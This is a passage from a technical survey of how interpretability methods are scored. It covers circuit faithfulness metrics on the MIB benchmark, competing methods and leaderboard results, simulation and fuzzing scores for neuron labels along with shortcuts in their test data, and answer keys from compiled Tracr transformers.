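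A circuit can have a CMD of 0 without matching the network on any question, because the scorer averages over questions before comparing the two. If the full network scores 4.0 on each of two questions and the circuit scores 2.0 on one and 6.0 on the other, both average 4.0 and the distance is zero. Averaging also gives rare failures little weight. Llama-3.1 answers 944 of the 1,000 public subtraction questions correctly, and a circuit could omit whatever causes the other 56 errors with almost no effect on its CMD.

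Both areas also give most of the weight to large circuits. In the sums above, the circuit with half of the network's connections accounts for 40% of the total, while the four smallest circuits, which each have at most 1% of the connections, together account for 1.4%. This is a problem because people look for circuits mainly in the hope of finding small ones, and a circuit with half the network is hardly an explanation.

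The random baseline reflects this too. If connections are ranked at random and faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the network, then rises steadily to 1, the CMD is 0.75 and the CPR is 0.25. Random circuits in MIB have similar CMDs, between 0.68 and 0.75.

### Methods for finding circuits

The direct way to rank connections is to ablate each one and measure the change in the output. This needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which tells how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. For a component with activation $h(b)$ on the original input $b$ and $h(s)$ on the counterfactual input $s$, the estimate is:

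$$\text{importance} = \big(h(b) - h(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

The estimate is approximate because the output is not a linear function of the activation. Integrated gradients refines it by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Mask learning instead gives every connection an adjustable weight and trains these weights so that the model still performs the task when most of them are small.

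Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients improved on plain attribution patching and most other methods, and that mask learning also did well. Circuits made of connections scored better than circuits made of whole components. But on the challenging science questions, plain attribution patching did better than the two versions with integrated gradients, with a CMD of 0.18 on the hidden test set compared with 0.22 and 0.37.

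They also found that searching for a circuit works best with counterfactual activations. On the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average activations. This comparison favours the counterfactual version, because the scorer used counterfactual activations for both. It mainly confirms Miller and colleagues' warning that the best circuit under one ablation can be a poor one under another.

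Later methods have changed the ranking again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which adjusts how gradients pass through each part of a transformer, had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

Nobody knows the correct circuits in these four models, so none of these figures measures how close a method comes to the best possible circuit. MIB therefore adds a fifth model, InterpBench, which the organisers trained to contain a known circuit.

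### Scoring a located variable

In the variable track, the submitter locates a variable from the organisers' algorithm. For addition, the variable is whether the units carry a one into the tens. For the multiple-choice task, the two variables are the position of the right answer in the list and the letter the model should output.

The submission supplies the featuriser $\mathcal{F}$, its inverse $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ and the list $\Pi$ of coordinates to swap. Suppose the base input is 13 + 25, where nothing carries, and the counterfactual input is 17 + 28, where a one does. The scorer proceeds as follows:

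1. It runs the model on both inputs and takes the activations at the chosen site, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{cf}}$.
2. It applies $\mathcal{F}$ to both.
3. It overwrites the coordinates in $\Pi$ of the base version with those of the counterfactual version and leaves the others alone.
4. It applies $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, puts the result back into the model's run on 13 + 25, and lets the model finish.
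5. It makes the same change in the algorithm, setting the carry to one, and checks whether the two outputs match.

The algorithm keeps the units digit at 8 and adds one to the tens digit, so the expected answer is 48. If the model still answers 38, the chosen coordinates do not hold the carry, or the model doesn't use it. If the model answers 45, the coordinates probably hold far more than the carry, because 45 is the answer to the other question. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy described in the previous section.

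A submission can name a site in every layer. Its score is the average over layers, reported alongside the result for the best single layer. Averaging matters because the best layer often fails to separate good methods from trivial ones. For example, a naive baseline swaps the whole activation vector without a featuriser. In Llama-3.1, it reaches 100% for the answer letter at the best layer, presumably because the swap only needs to transfer the letter there. It averages 77% over layers, compared with 94% for distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation.

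Mueller and colleagues compared this trained rotation with methods that keep the coordinates fixed and learn only which ones to swap. The coordinates can be the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector or its principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. They can also be the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Sparse autoencoders are popular because they learn without labels and many of their features seem to have a recognisable meaning.

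The table gives Llama-3.1 results averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows come from a team in the 2025 contest.

| Method | Carry | Position of answer | Answer letter | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rotation | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 58 (64) |
| Ordinary dimensions | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 48 (54) |
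| Sparse autoencoder features | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 47 (53) |
| Rotation with tanh | 53 (65) | – | – | 70 (79) |
| Rotation with extra layers | – | 81 (94) | 95 (100) | 70 (78) |

Sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary dimensions on all four variables. The same procedure selected the coordinates in both cases, so the difference comes from the coordinates themselves. Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent of a city in Gemma-2, where the features scored 72% at their best layer and the ordinary dimensions scored 71% at theirs. Even there, the features had a lower average over layers (64% against 66%). The autoencoders' results also varied widely, sometimes coming close to the best methods and sometimes to the worst.

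This is fairly strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to locate variables chosen in advance, but that is a narrow purpose. The organisers chose the variables and had examples that differ in exactly those variables. Anyone with such examples can train a rotation for the variable they want. A sparse autoencoder might still help someone who doesn't know which variables to look for, but MIB does not test that.

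Even the best available method can score poorly. In Gemma-2, the trained rotation located the carry with an accuracy of 31% on average and 35% at the best layer. Either the method fails to find the carry or Gemma-2 does not add by carrying ones, and we cannot tell which from the score.

### The 2025 shared task

In May 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited teams to compete on MIB. Four teams entered ten methods by the August deadline. Three teams worked on circuits and one on variables.

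Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods for finding circuits. One version averages the importance scores from three variants of attribution patching. Another starts mask learning from the scores of a fast method. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual importance scores but selected connections more carefully. A connection can seem to help on some questions and hurt on others, so they recomputed the scores on random resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful connections and filled the rest with those with the largest effect in either direction. Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the input to the output.

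The results on the Mary-and-John sentences, from the hidden test set, include the strongest baselines for comparison:

| Method | GPT-2 CPR | GPT-2 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.75 | – | 0.72 |
| Exact ablation of each connection | 2.30 | – | 1.21 | – |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid combination | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
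| Careful selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Complete paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The hybrid combination had the highest CPR in both models, though its lead over exact ablation in GPT-2 was small. On CMD there was little room for improvement, and the careful selection gained about 0.01. In the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1 it did much worse than the baselines, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. They give no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance, particularly in the multiple-choice task, which has a small hidden set.

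The hybrid combination's CPR of 2.43 and CMD of 0.03 appear in the same row but must come from different sets of circuits. CMD, the area between a curve and 1, is at least as large as the amount by which CPR, the area under the curve, exceeds 1. A set of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must therefore have a CMD of at least 1.43. The two sets probably differ in how their connections were chosen. Choosing the connections with the most positive scores produces overshoot, while choosing those with the largest scores of either sign also includes parts that work against the answer. The table thus shows that the method can supply a circuit for either purpose, but no single circuit in the table is good at both.

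Hirlimann and colleagues, the team in the variable track, extended the trained rotation in two ways. One version passes the coordinates through tanh, a function that maps every number to between −1 and 1, and the other adds a small MLP. On RAVEL, accuracy in Llama-3.1 rose from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. Accuracy improved by at most four points in the multiple-choice task, and on the carry the tanh version scored one point lower than the ordinary rotation.

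Unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to any network, so the new featurisers may have computed the variables rather than found them. Arad and colleagues raise this concern and call for more controls. Two details make the gains a little less suspicious. The MLP operates only during training, and the much less flexible tanh version did about as well. If the featurisers had computed the variables themselves, we would expect the more flexible one to do clearly better. This is only indirect evidence, and the random-weights control from the previous section would be more convincing.

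### The leaderboard in September 2026

MIB kept its leaderboard open after the contest. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method led the circuit track in September 2026. Its average score on the hidden test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On individual model-task pairs, it beat the runner-up by 46% to 343%.

The method is a form of mask learning. Every connection has a score, and at each training step the program draws a random circuit size. Connections with high scores keep most of their own activation, while the others receive mostly the counterfactual one:

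$$h^{*} = \alpha\,h + (1-\alpha)\,h(s)$$

Each connection has an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that rises with the connection's score, and these values add up to the chosen size. Training adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to give the original answer. Because the size keeps changing during training, a single ranking works for both small and large circuits. Earlier forms of mask learning needed a new run for each size, which took about 50 times as much compute.

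The leaderboard score of 5.6 is an average CPR. The full network always has a faithfulness of 1 and carries a quarter of the weight in that average, so the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 7. This means that they raise the logit difference in favor of the right answer, measured from the empty circuit, about seven times as much as the full model does. By the same inequality as before, the CMD would be at least 4.6, about six times that of random circuits. Arora and colleagues trained the method to make the logit difference as large as possible, so this overshoot is expected.

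A comparison in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) confirms this for circuits made of whole components. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues used MIB's public test set to score the Matryoshka circuits released by Arora and colleagues, along with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Their CMD averages about 0.92 over the twelve pairs, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner's circuits. The first place on the leaderboard therefore shows that Arora and colleagues can find the parts of a model that push hardest towards the right answer, but it is poor evidence that they have found the mechanism.

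Arora and colleagues themselves describe the flaws of CPR. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half gets the same CPR as a perfect circuit. They propose a measure called compactness, which uses only the share of questions on which the circuit prefers the right answer, so a circuit gains nothing from preferring it more strongly. Compactness also spaces the sizes logarithmically, so the step from 0.1% to 0.2% of the network counts as much as the step from 10% to 20%.

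Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same spacing but keep faithfulness, capped at 1. In one of their examples, one series of circuits preserves the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards, while another preserves none of it below about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second series scores better under CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better under CMD, but the first scores better under the new measure (0.76 against 0.59). The Matryoshka circuits also do well under the new measure because they preserve the behaviour at small sizes, so overshoot does not explain all of their lead.

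Logarithmic spacing is better than MIB's spacing for people who want small circuits. The cap at 1 is harder to defend because, although it stops overshoot from earning extra credit, a circuit that omits every inhibitory part can still get the full score. Combining logarithmic spacing with the distance from 1 would be better for judging whether a circuit captures the mechanism.

### Removing the circuit

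Every measure so far keeps the circuit and ablates the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone, $N \setminus C$. They call the share of the behaviour that disappears "kill":

$$\mathrm{kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the network still scores 3.4 without the earlier circuit, whose faithfulness was 0.70, the kill is $(4.0-3.4)/3.0 = 0.20$. The circuit can do most of the task, but removing it lowers the network's score only a little because other parts take over.

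GPT-2 small compensates for ablated heads on the Mary-and-John sentences. Its name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers had an effect of 0.14, while ablating the backups had an effect of 0.74, so these numbers would rank the backups first. They then held some of the later components at their original values to keep them from compensating, and averaged over many choices of which components to hold. The name movers then had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

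A high kill can also be misleading, since ablating heads that the model needs for everything will destroy any behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore ablate the same circuit on the model's other tasks and subtract the average damage there. In Qwen3, attribution patching with integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks. After the subtraction, its score was negative on three tasks, so ablating its circuits for those tasks damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended ones. The method had picked many of the same heads for different tasks.

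JuntaLearner scores only slightly higher on these additional measures than the simplest competitor, which ranks heads by exact ablation. Across fifteen model-task pairs, with one setting per model, JuntaLearner's average kill was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the ranking. After subtracting the damage to other tasks, the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. The Matryoshka circuits had nearly the same faithfulness as both (0.58 against 0.59) but scored only 0.55 and 0.36 on the other two measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that each method does best on the measure that matches its training, because Matryoshka training ablates everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner's training ablates the circuit itself.

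A benchmark that reported only faithfulness would not have shown this difference. For that reason, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports its measures separately and does not combine them into a single score. Contest organisers have to rank entrants, so they must either pick one measure or decide how much weight to give each.

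## How can an explanation written in words be scored?

A reader, usually a language model, uses the written explanation to predict what the component will do in each test case, because text can't be run like code. A program then compares these predictions with what the network does. This method works even when nobody knows the correct explanation beforehand, which an LLM judge would need as an answer key.

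### From a label to a number

Most of this work concerns single neurons or the features of sparse autoencoders. A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and its activation is a single number for each token. The explanation is a label of a few words that describes what makes the neuron fire, meaning that its activation is large.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The reader, also GPT-4, then saw the label and a passage of text and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$:

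$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The sums run over every token in every test passage, and a bar stands for an average. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so the reader doesn't need to know the scale of the neuron's activations.

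Suppose that a neuron fires on dogs. One author labels it "dogs" and another labels it "animals". With invented numbers, the scorer might get:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| chased | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.99** | **0.58** |

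Simulation needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues (2025), who labelled millions of sparse autoencoder features, added two scores that take less computation because they need only one yes-or-no answer per excerpt. In detection, the reader decides whether anything in the excerpt fits the label. In fuzzing, the software marks some of the tokens and the reader decides whether the marked tokens fit.

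Both use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active excerpts that the reader accepts and the share of inactive excerpts that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. If the excerpt "The cat slept" does not activate the neuron, a reader given the label "animals" will wrongly accept it in detection, while a reader given "dogs" will reject it.

### What a good score leaves out

The label "animals" did badly above only because the sentence contained a cat. If the last word were "ball", with an activation of 0, both labels would score 0.99. Bills and colleagues tested each label on the passages that activate the neuron most and on random passages. For this neuron, the top passages would all mention dogs and few random ones would mention any animal, so being too broad would barely lower the score for "animals". To catch labels that are too broad, the scorer has to include near misses,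 such as passages about cats and horses.

Weak activations hardly affect the score either. The label "dogs" predicts no activation on "chased" and "black", where the neuron fires weakly, and this lowers its score by only about 0.01. Missing these weak activations may not matter much. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. But that is an average over ordinary text, and the effect could still be large on a few unusual inputs.

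A label can also predict perfectly when a neuron fires without describing how the neuron affects the model's output. The dog neuron might make "barked" more likely as the next word, make "purred" less likely, or have no effect, and the label "dogs" would score 0.99 in all three cases. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2023) for the finding that an explanation can predict a neuron's activations well but miss its causal role. It also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders get good scores of this kind on transformers with random weights.

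Tigges and colleagues come closer to testing a neuron's effect. They had a model predict the neuron's strong activations from its description and measured how well these predictions compensated for ablating the neuron. The predictions made up for 73% of the recoverable damage. This partly answers the objection from Hayes and colleagues that nobody can put a sentence into a network in place of a component. However, the network's own weights presumably still determine what the restored activation does next, so a description could pass without mentioning the neuron's effect. To test the effect, a scorer would have to ask the reader about it directly, for instance which next words become less likely after ablation.

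### Good scores without the explanation

A reader may not need the explanation to do well on the test. Chen examined the test data of several public tools and found simple rules that score well without using the label or the words of the excerpt.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, stores the results of fuzzing tests. Chen randomly sampled 500 features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, which together had 1,001 stored runs by LLM readers. The site cuts each active excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The marks in active excerpts almost always include the middle token. Those in inactive excerpts almost never do, because the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time and so marks the same positions.

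A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked therefore has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLM readers. Counting the marks works nearly as well, because inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. The counts differ because the software uses a different threshold for how many tokens to mark in each type of excerpt.

The same kind of problem appears in different forms elsewhere:

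| Test data | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | LLM reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the number of marks differs from that in inactive excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2 | The same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi | "Yes" if position 24 has no mark | 0.978 | – |
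| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first four rows give balanced accuracy in fuzzing, and the last gives correlation in simulation. Delphi is the software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work. Its current version no longer puts the peak in the middle by default, but it marks position 24 in every inactive excerpt and in only 4.3% of active ones. The rule in the table therefore accepts 95.7% of active excerpts and rejects every inactive one. Delphi also has the more familiar flaw of testing labels on excerpts that were used to write them, which make up 10 of the 50 active test excerpts for each feature.

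Chen gives a limit on what any rule of this kind can achieve. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in active and inactive excerpts. For a rule $g$ that looks only at the marks:

$$\mathrm{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of mark patterns. If TV is 0, the marks carry no information and every such rule scores exactly 0.5.

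The OpenAI data have no marks, but the files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. GPT-4 never saw this order, but the rule shows that a reader could beat GPT-4's score of 0.160 just by recognising active passages, without knowing which words in them make the neuron fire. Predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would score 0.288.

The figures for Neuronpedia are somewhat uncertain because the site does not store which tokens it marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marked positions in inactive excerpts were instead random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly better than the LLM readers. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions.

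### Did the shortcuts change the results?

LLM readers may not use a shortcut even when one exists. The middle-token rule gives "no" for 11 active excerpts in which the middle token had no mark, but three LLM readers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. They also rejected all five inactive excerpts that had a mark in the middle. These readers were apparently not following the middle token, though there are too few cases to be sure. They may have used the number of marks, since their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

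Chen then tested whether the shortcuts affect which features score best. For 49 features, Chen built new test data without the position cue and ran simulation scoring on the original and new data with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The rank correlation between the original scores and the middle-token rule's scores was lower, at 0.51. These results did not meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for concluding that the shortcut had distorted the ranking.

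However, the same criterion detected a distortion in artificial rankings only when the shortcut contributed at least about 60% of the score, so it could easily have missed a smaller distortion. The average may also have fallen partly because the two sets differ in other ways, such as the new excerpts being longer.

A contest has to rank different labels for the same feature, which turned out to be harder. Chen scored 105 labels for the 49 features. When Chen split a test set in half, the highest-scoring label differed between the two halves for 25% to 31% of the features. With about ten excerpts per feature in the new set, the choice of excerpts could decide whether an author wins, even if the data contains no shortcut.

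Organisers who want to train their own reader have more reason to worry. A small model that Chen trained with labels on Neuronpedia's excerpts scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new data, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

### Repairing the test data

Chen removed the position cue by cutting 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. On these excerpts, always predicting the middle token scores 0.003, and always predicting the best single position for all features, chosen with hindsight, scores 0.015. An earlier attempt joined four of the old excerpts into one passage, but this left the peaks in the middle of each piece. A rule given the positions of the pieces scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

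Rebuilding such data also requires putting GPT-2's start-of-text marker before each text. Without it, the first word produces very large activations. The median correlation between the recomputed values and those on Neuronpedia was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it.

For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each inactive excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen active excerpt of the same length. The marks then have the same distribution in active and inactive excerpts, so no rule based only on the marks can score above 0.5 on average. Chen worked out this fix but did not build or test the data.

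The passage cue is harder to remove, because a test needs both active and inactive passages. Chen therefore splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{s\,\hat{s}}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between passage averages, $s$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{s}$ is the same share for the predictions. On the new excerpts, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 comes from within passages and 0.045 from between them (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding), so most of its score comes from picking out the right words. On OpenAI's data, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, but 0.027 of this came from telling passages apart.

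The most useful control, and the easiest to run, is to give the reader a label that belongs to another feature and check that the score collapses. With the wrong label, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 on the new excerpts, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

A reader can pass the control without being good. Llama-3.1-8B clearly used the labels, but it was not distinguishable from a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature.

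### Why the author should not be the reader

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes MechHypoBench, a benchmark that tests written explanations by the changes they predict. It covers scientific mechanisms, such as how a catalyst loses its effect, rather than neural networks. But the scoring problem is much the same, because an AI agent writes a free-text explanation and a program has to grade it.

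Each of the 300 tasks starts from a mechanism in a published paper. Xie and colleagues turn the mechanism into a graph with equations and numbers, then use it to generate responses for conditions taken from an unrelated real dataset. They also replace scientific terms that could identify the paper, so the agent can't rely on remembering it. The agent studies some of the resulting observations and writes its hypothesis.

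The hidden test consists of matched comparisons. Each is a question about whether the response rises, falls or stays the same between two conditions that differ in exactly one respect. In the catalyst example, the two conditions might differ only in reactant concentration.

The agent doesn't answer these questions itself, because it could draw on data and calculations that it never put into its hypothesis. A vague text by a well-informed author would then get a good score. Instead, a separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and the descriptions of the comparisons. It gives a probability for each of the three answers, which lets it express doubt where the text is unclear. A program checks the most probable answer against the mechanism and averages the results:

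| Text given to the reader | Correct on easy tasks | Correct on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypothesis from another task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Even a correct explanation in words loses 12 to 17 points, so a purely verbal hypothesis should not be expected to score 100%. An irrelevant hypothesis, used as a control, scores nearly 40%, slightly above the 33% expected from random guessing, so a score of 40% is not by itself evidence of partial understanding.

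Several other agents got 28% to 34% correct on hard tasks, worse than the irrelevant hypotheses. This was partly because the agents sometimes produced no valid answer, and Xie and colleagues gave those cases the score for no hypothesis.

They also report a score that penalises confident mistakes:

$$\mathrm{MCNLL} = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \log p(\text{correct answer to } q)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of comparisons, and lower scores are better. A reader who gave every answer a probability of one third would score $\log 3$, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. The best agent scored 0.93 on easy tasks but 1.32 on hard ones. On hard tasks, its hypotheses made the reader confident in wrong answers often enough that assigning equal probabilities would have scored better.

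Matched comparisons would suit neurons too. For a neuron that responds to dogs, the scorer could show the reader "Her dog chased a ball" and then "Her horse chased a ball", and ask whether the activation rises, falls or stays the same. It would fall, but a reader who had only the label "animals" would expect no change. Most random pairs of passages would not separate that label from "dogs".

A separate reader can misunderstand a correct text or fill gaps with its own knowledge, and an author may tailor the text to that reader instead of describing the mechanism.

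### How many neurons have an explanation?

Even with a good reader and good data, somebody must decide what score or description is enough to call a neuron explained. This decision was central to a public dispute in October 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He works at Goodfire and had earlier started OpenAI's project on labelling neurons. His figures for language models differ enormously between then and now:

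| Network | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 random neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% of neuron poles |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job or two related jobs | About 97% of neuron poles |

The 2026 figure for GPT-2 XL comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neurons in newer models can respond strongly in both the positive and negative directions, and each side of a neuron's activation is called a pole. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and says about 2% to 4% of poles remain unexplained.

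The 1.7% and 90% figures both describe GPT-2 XL, so the neurons themselves cannot have become clearer. The tools improved, but what was measured also changed. In 2023 Bills and colleagues scored labels by how well they predicted activations. GPT-4's labels averaged 0.160 on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons that Chen sampled, so any demanding pass mark would exclude most of them. The later figure counts neurons that seem to have one main meaning, which a neuron could have even if no short label predicts its activations well. The blogger thezvi also warns that the two figures are not comparable. Measuring how much the tools improved would require scoring the old and new labels with the same reader on the same hidden passages.

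Cammarata says that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For example, he describes a neuron for the Titanic that also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. A strict judge could count several meanings for this neuron, while a judge who looked only at strong activations would count one. He considers the exact percentage unimportant and included it because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

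Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks several of the examples still look like neurons with multiple meanings, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

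The disagreement is clearest in the case of an image-model neuron that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, but Cammarata now says that it detects a pointed V shape. Whether "V shape" is one meaning or a convenient name for several is partly a matter of taste, but the two labels lead to different predictions. Someone using the label "cats and cars" would not expect the neuron to fire on a V-shaped flame, but IBTimes UK reports that it does. Testing the labels on new images like this would be more informative than arguing over how many meanings the neuron has.

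Nanda's other concern, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In a follow-up study in November, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. Their descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. But they acknowledge that some neurons have several meanings, which gives Nanda's concern some support. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The label "Colorado" would get almost full marks on ordinary text while missing that second role.

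The 95% figure comes from comparing active passages with random text, a test that a label can easily pass even if it is too broad. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is better evidence that the descriptions identify what drives a neuron, but it does not rule out other causes.

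Rare roles matter because people want explanations to help them anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has yet observed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that this was researchers' original hope. A label could predict a neuron correctly on nearly all ordinary passages and still fail on the unusual inputs where such behaviour would appear.

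## Where does the scorer get the right answer?

A neuron's label predicts when the neuron will fire, and a program can check that prediction against the network. A claim such as "this head counts earlier tokens" is harder to turn into checkable predictions, so many benchmarks compare such claims with an answer key. Writing the key requires knowing the correct mechanism, which nobody knows for certain in ordinary networks. Researchers have obtained answer keys by building networks around a chosen algorithm, training networks on a secret rule, and using other researchers' published explanations.

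Ideally, the answer key would be known to be correct, describe a network like those people want to understand, and be new to the submitter. An AI agent that saw the answer during its training can repeat it without examining the network. No existing key does well on all three criteria.

### Compiling a program into weights

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write it oneself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program in the RASP language into the weights of a transformer. Each RASP operation roughly corresponds to an MLP layer or an attention head.

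Take the program that computes the running fraction of tokens that are the letter x. On the input "x a c x", its first operation marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. Its second operation averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles it as follows:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited.
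3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It reserves separate coordinates in the activations for every variable.
6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. All the computation happens in one MLP layer and one attention head.

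This key is as certain as a key can be, because the compiler put the marking into the MLP and the averaging into the head. But the network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and its variables never share coordinates, whereas those in trained networks often seem to. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to translate Tracr weights back into RASP. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. An entrant in a contest on Tracr networks could therefore do well by learning the patterns the compiler produces, which would be useless on any other network.

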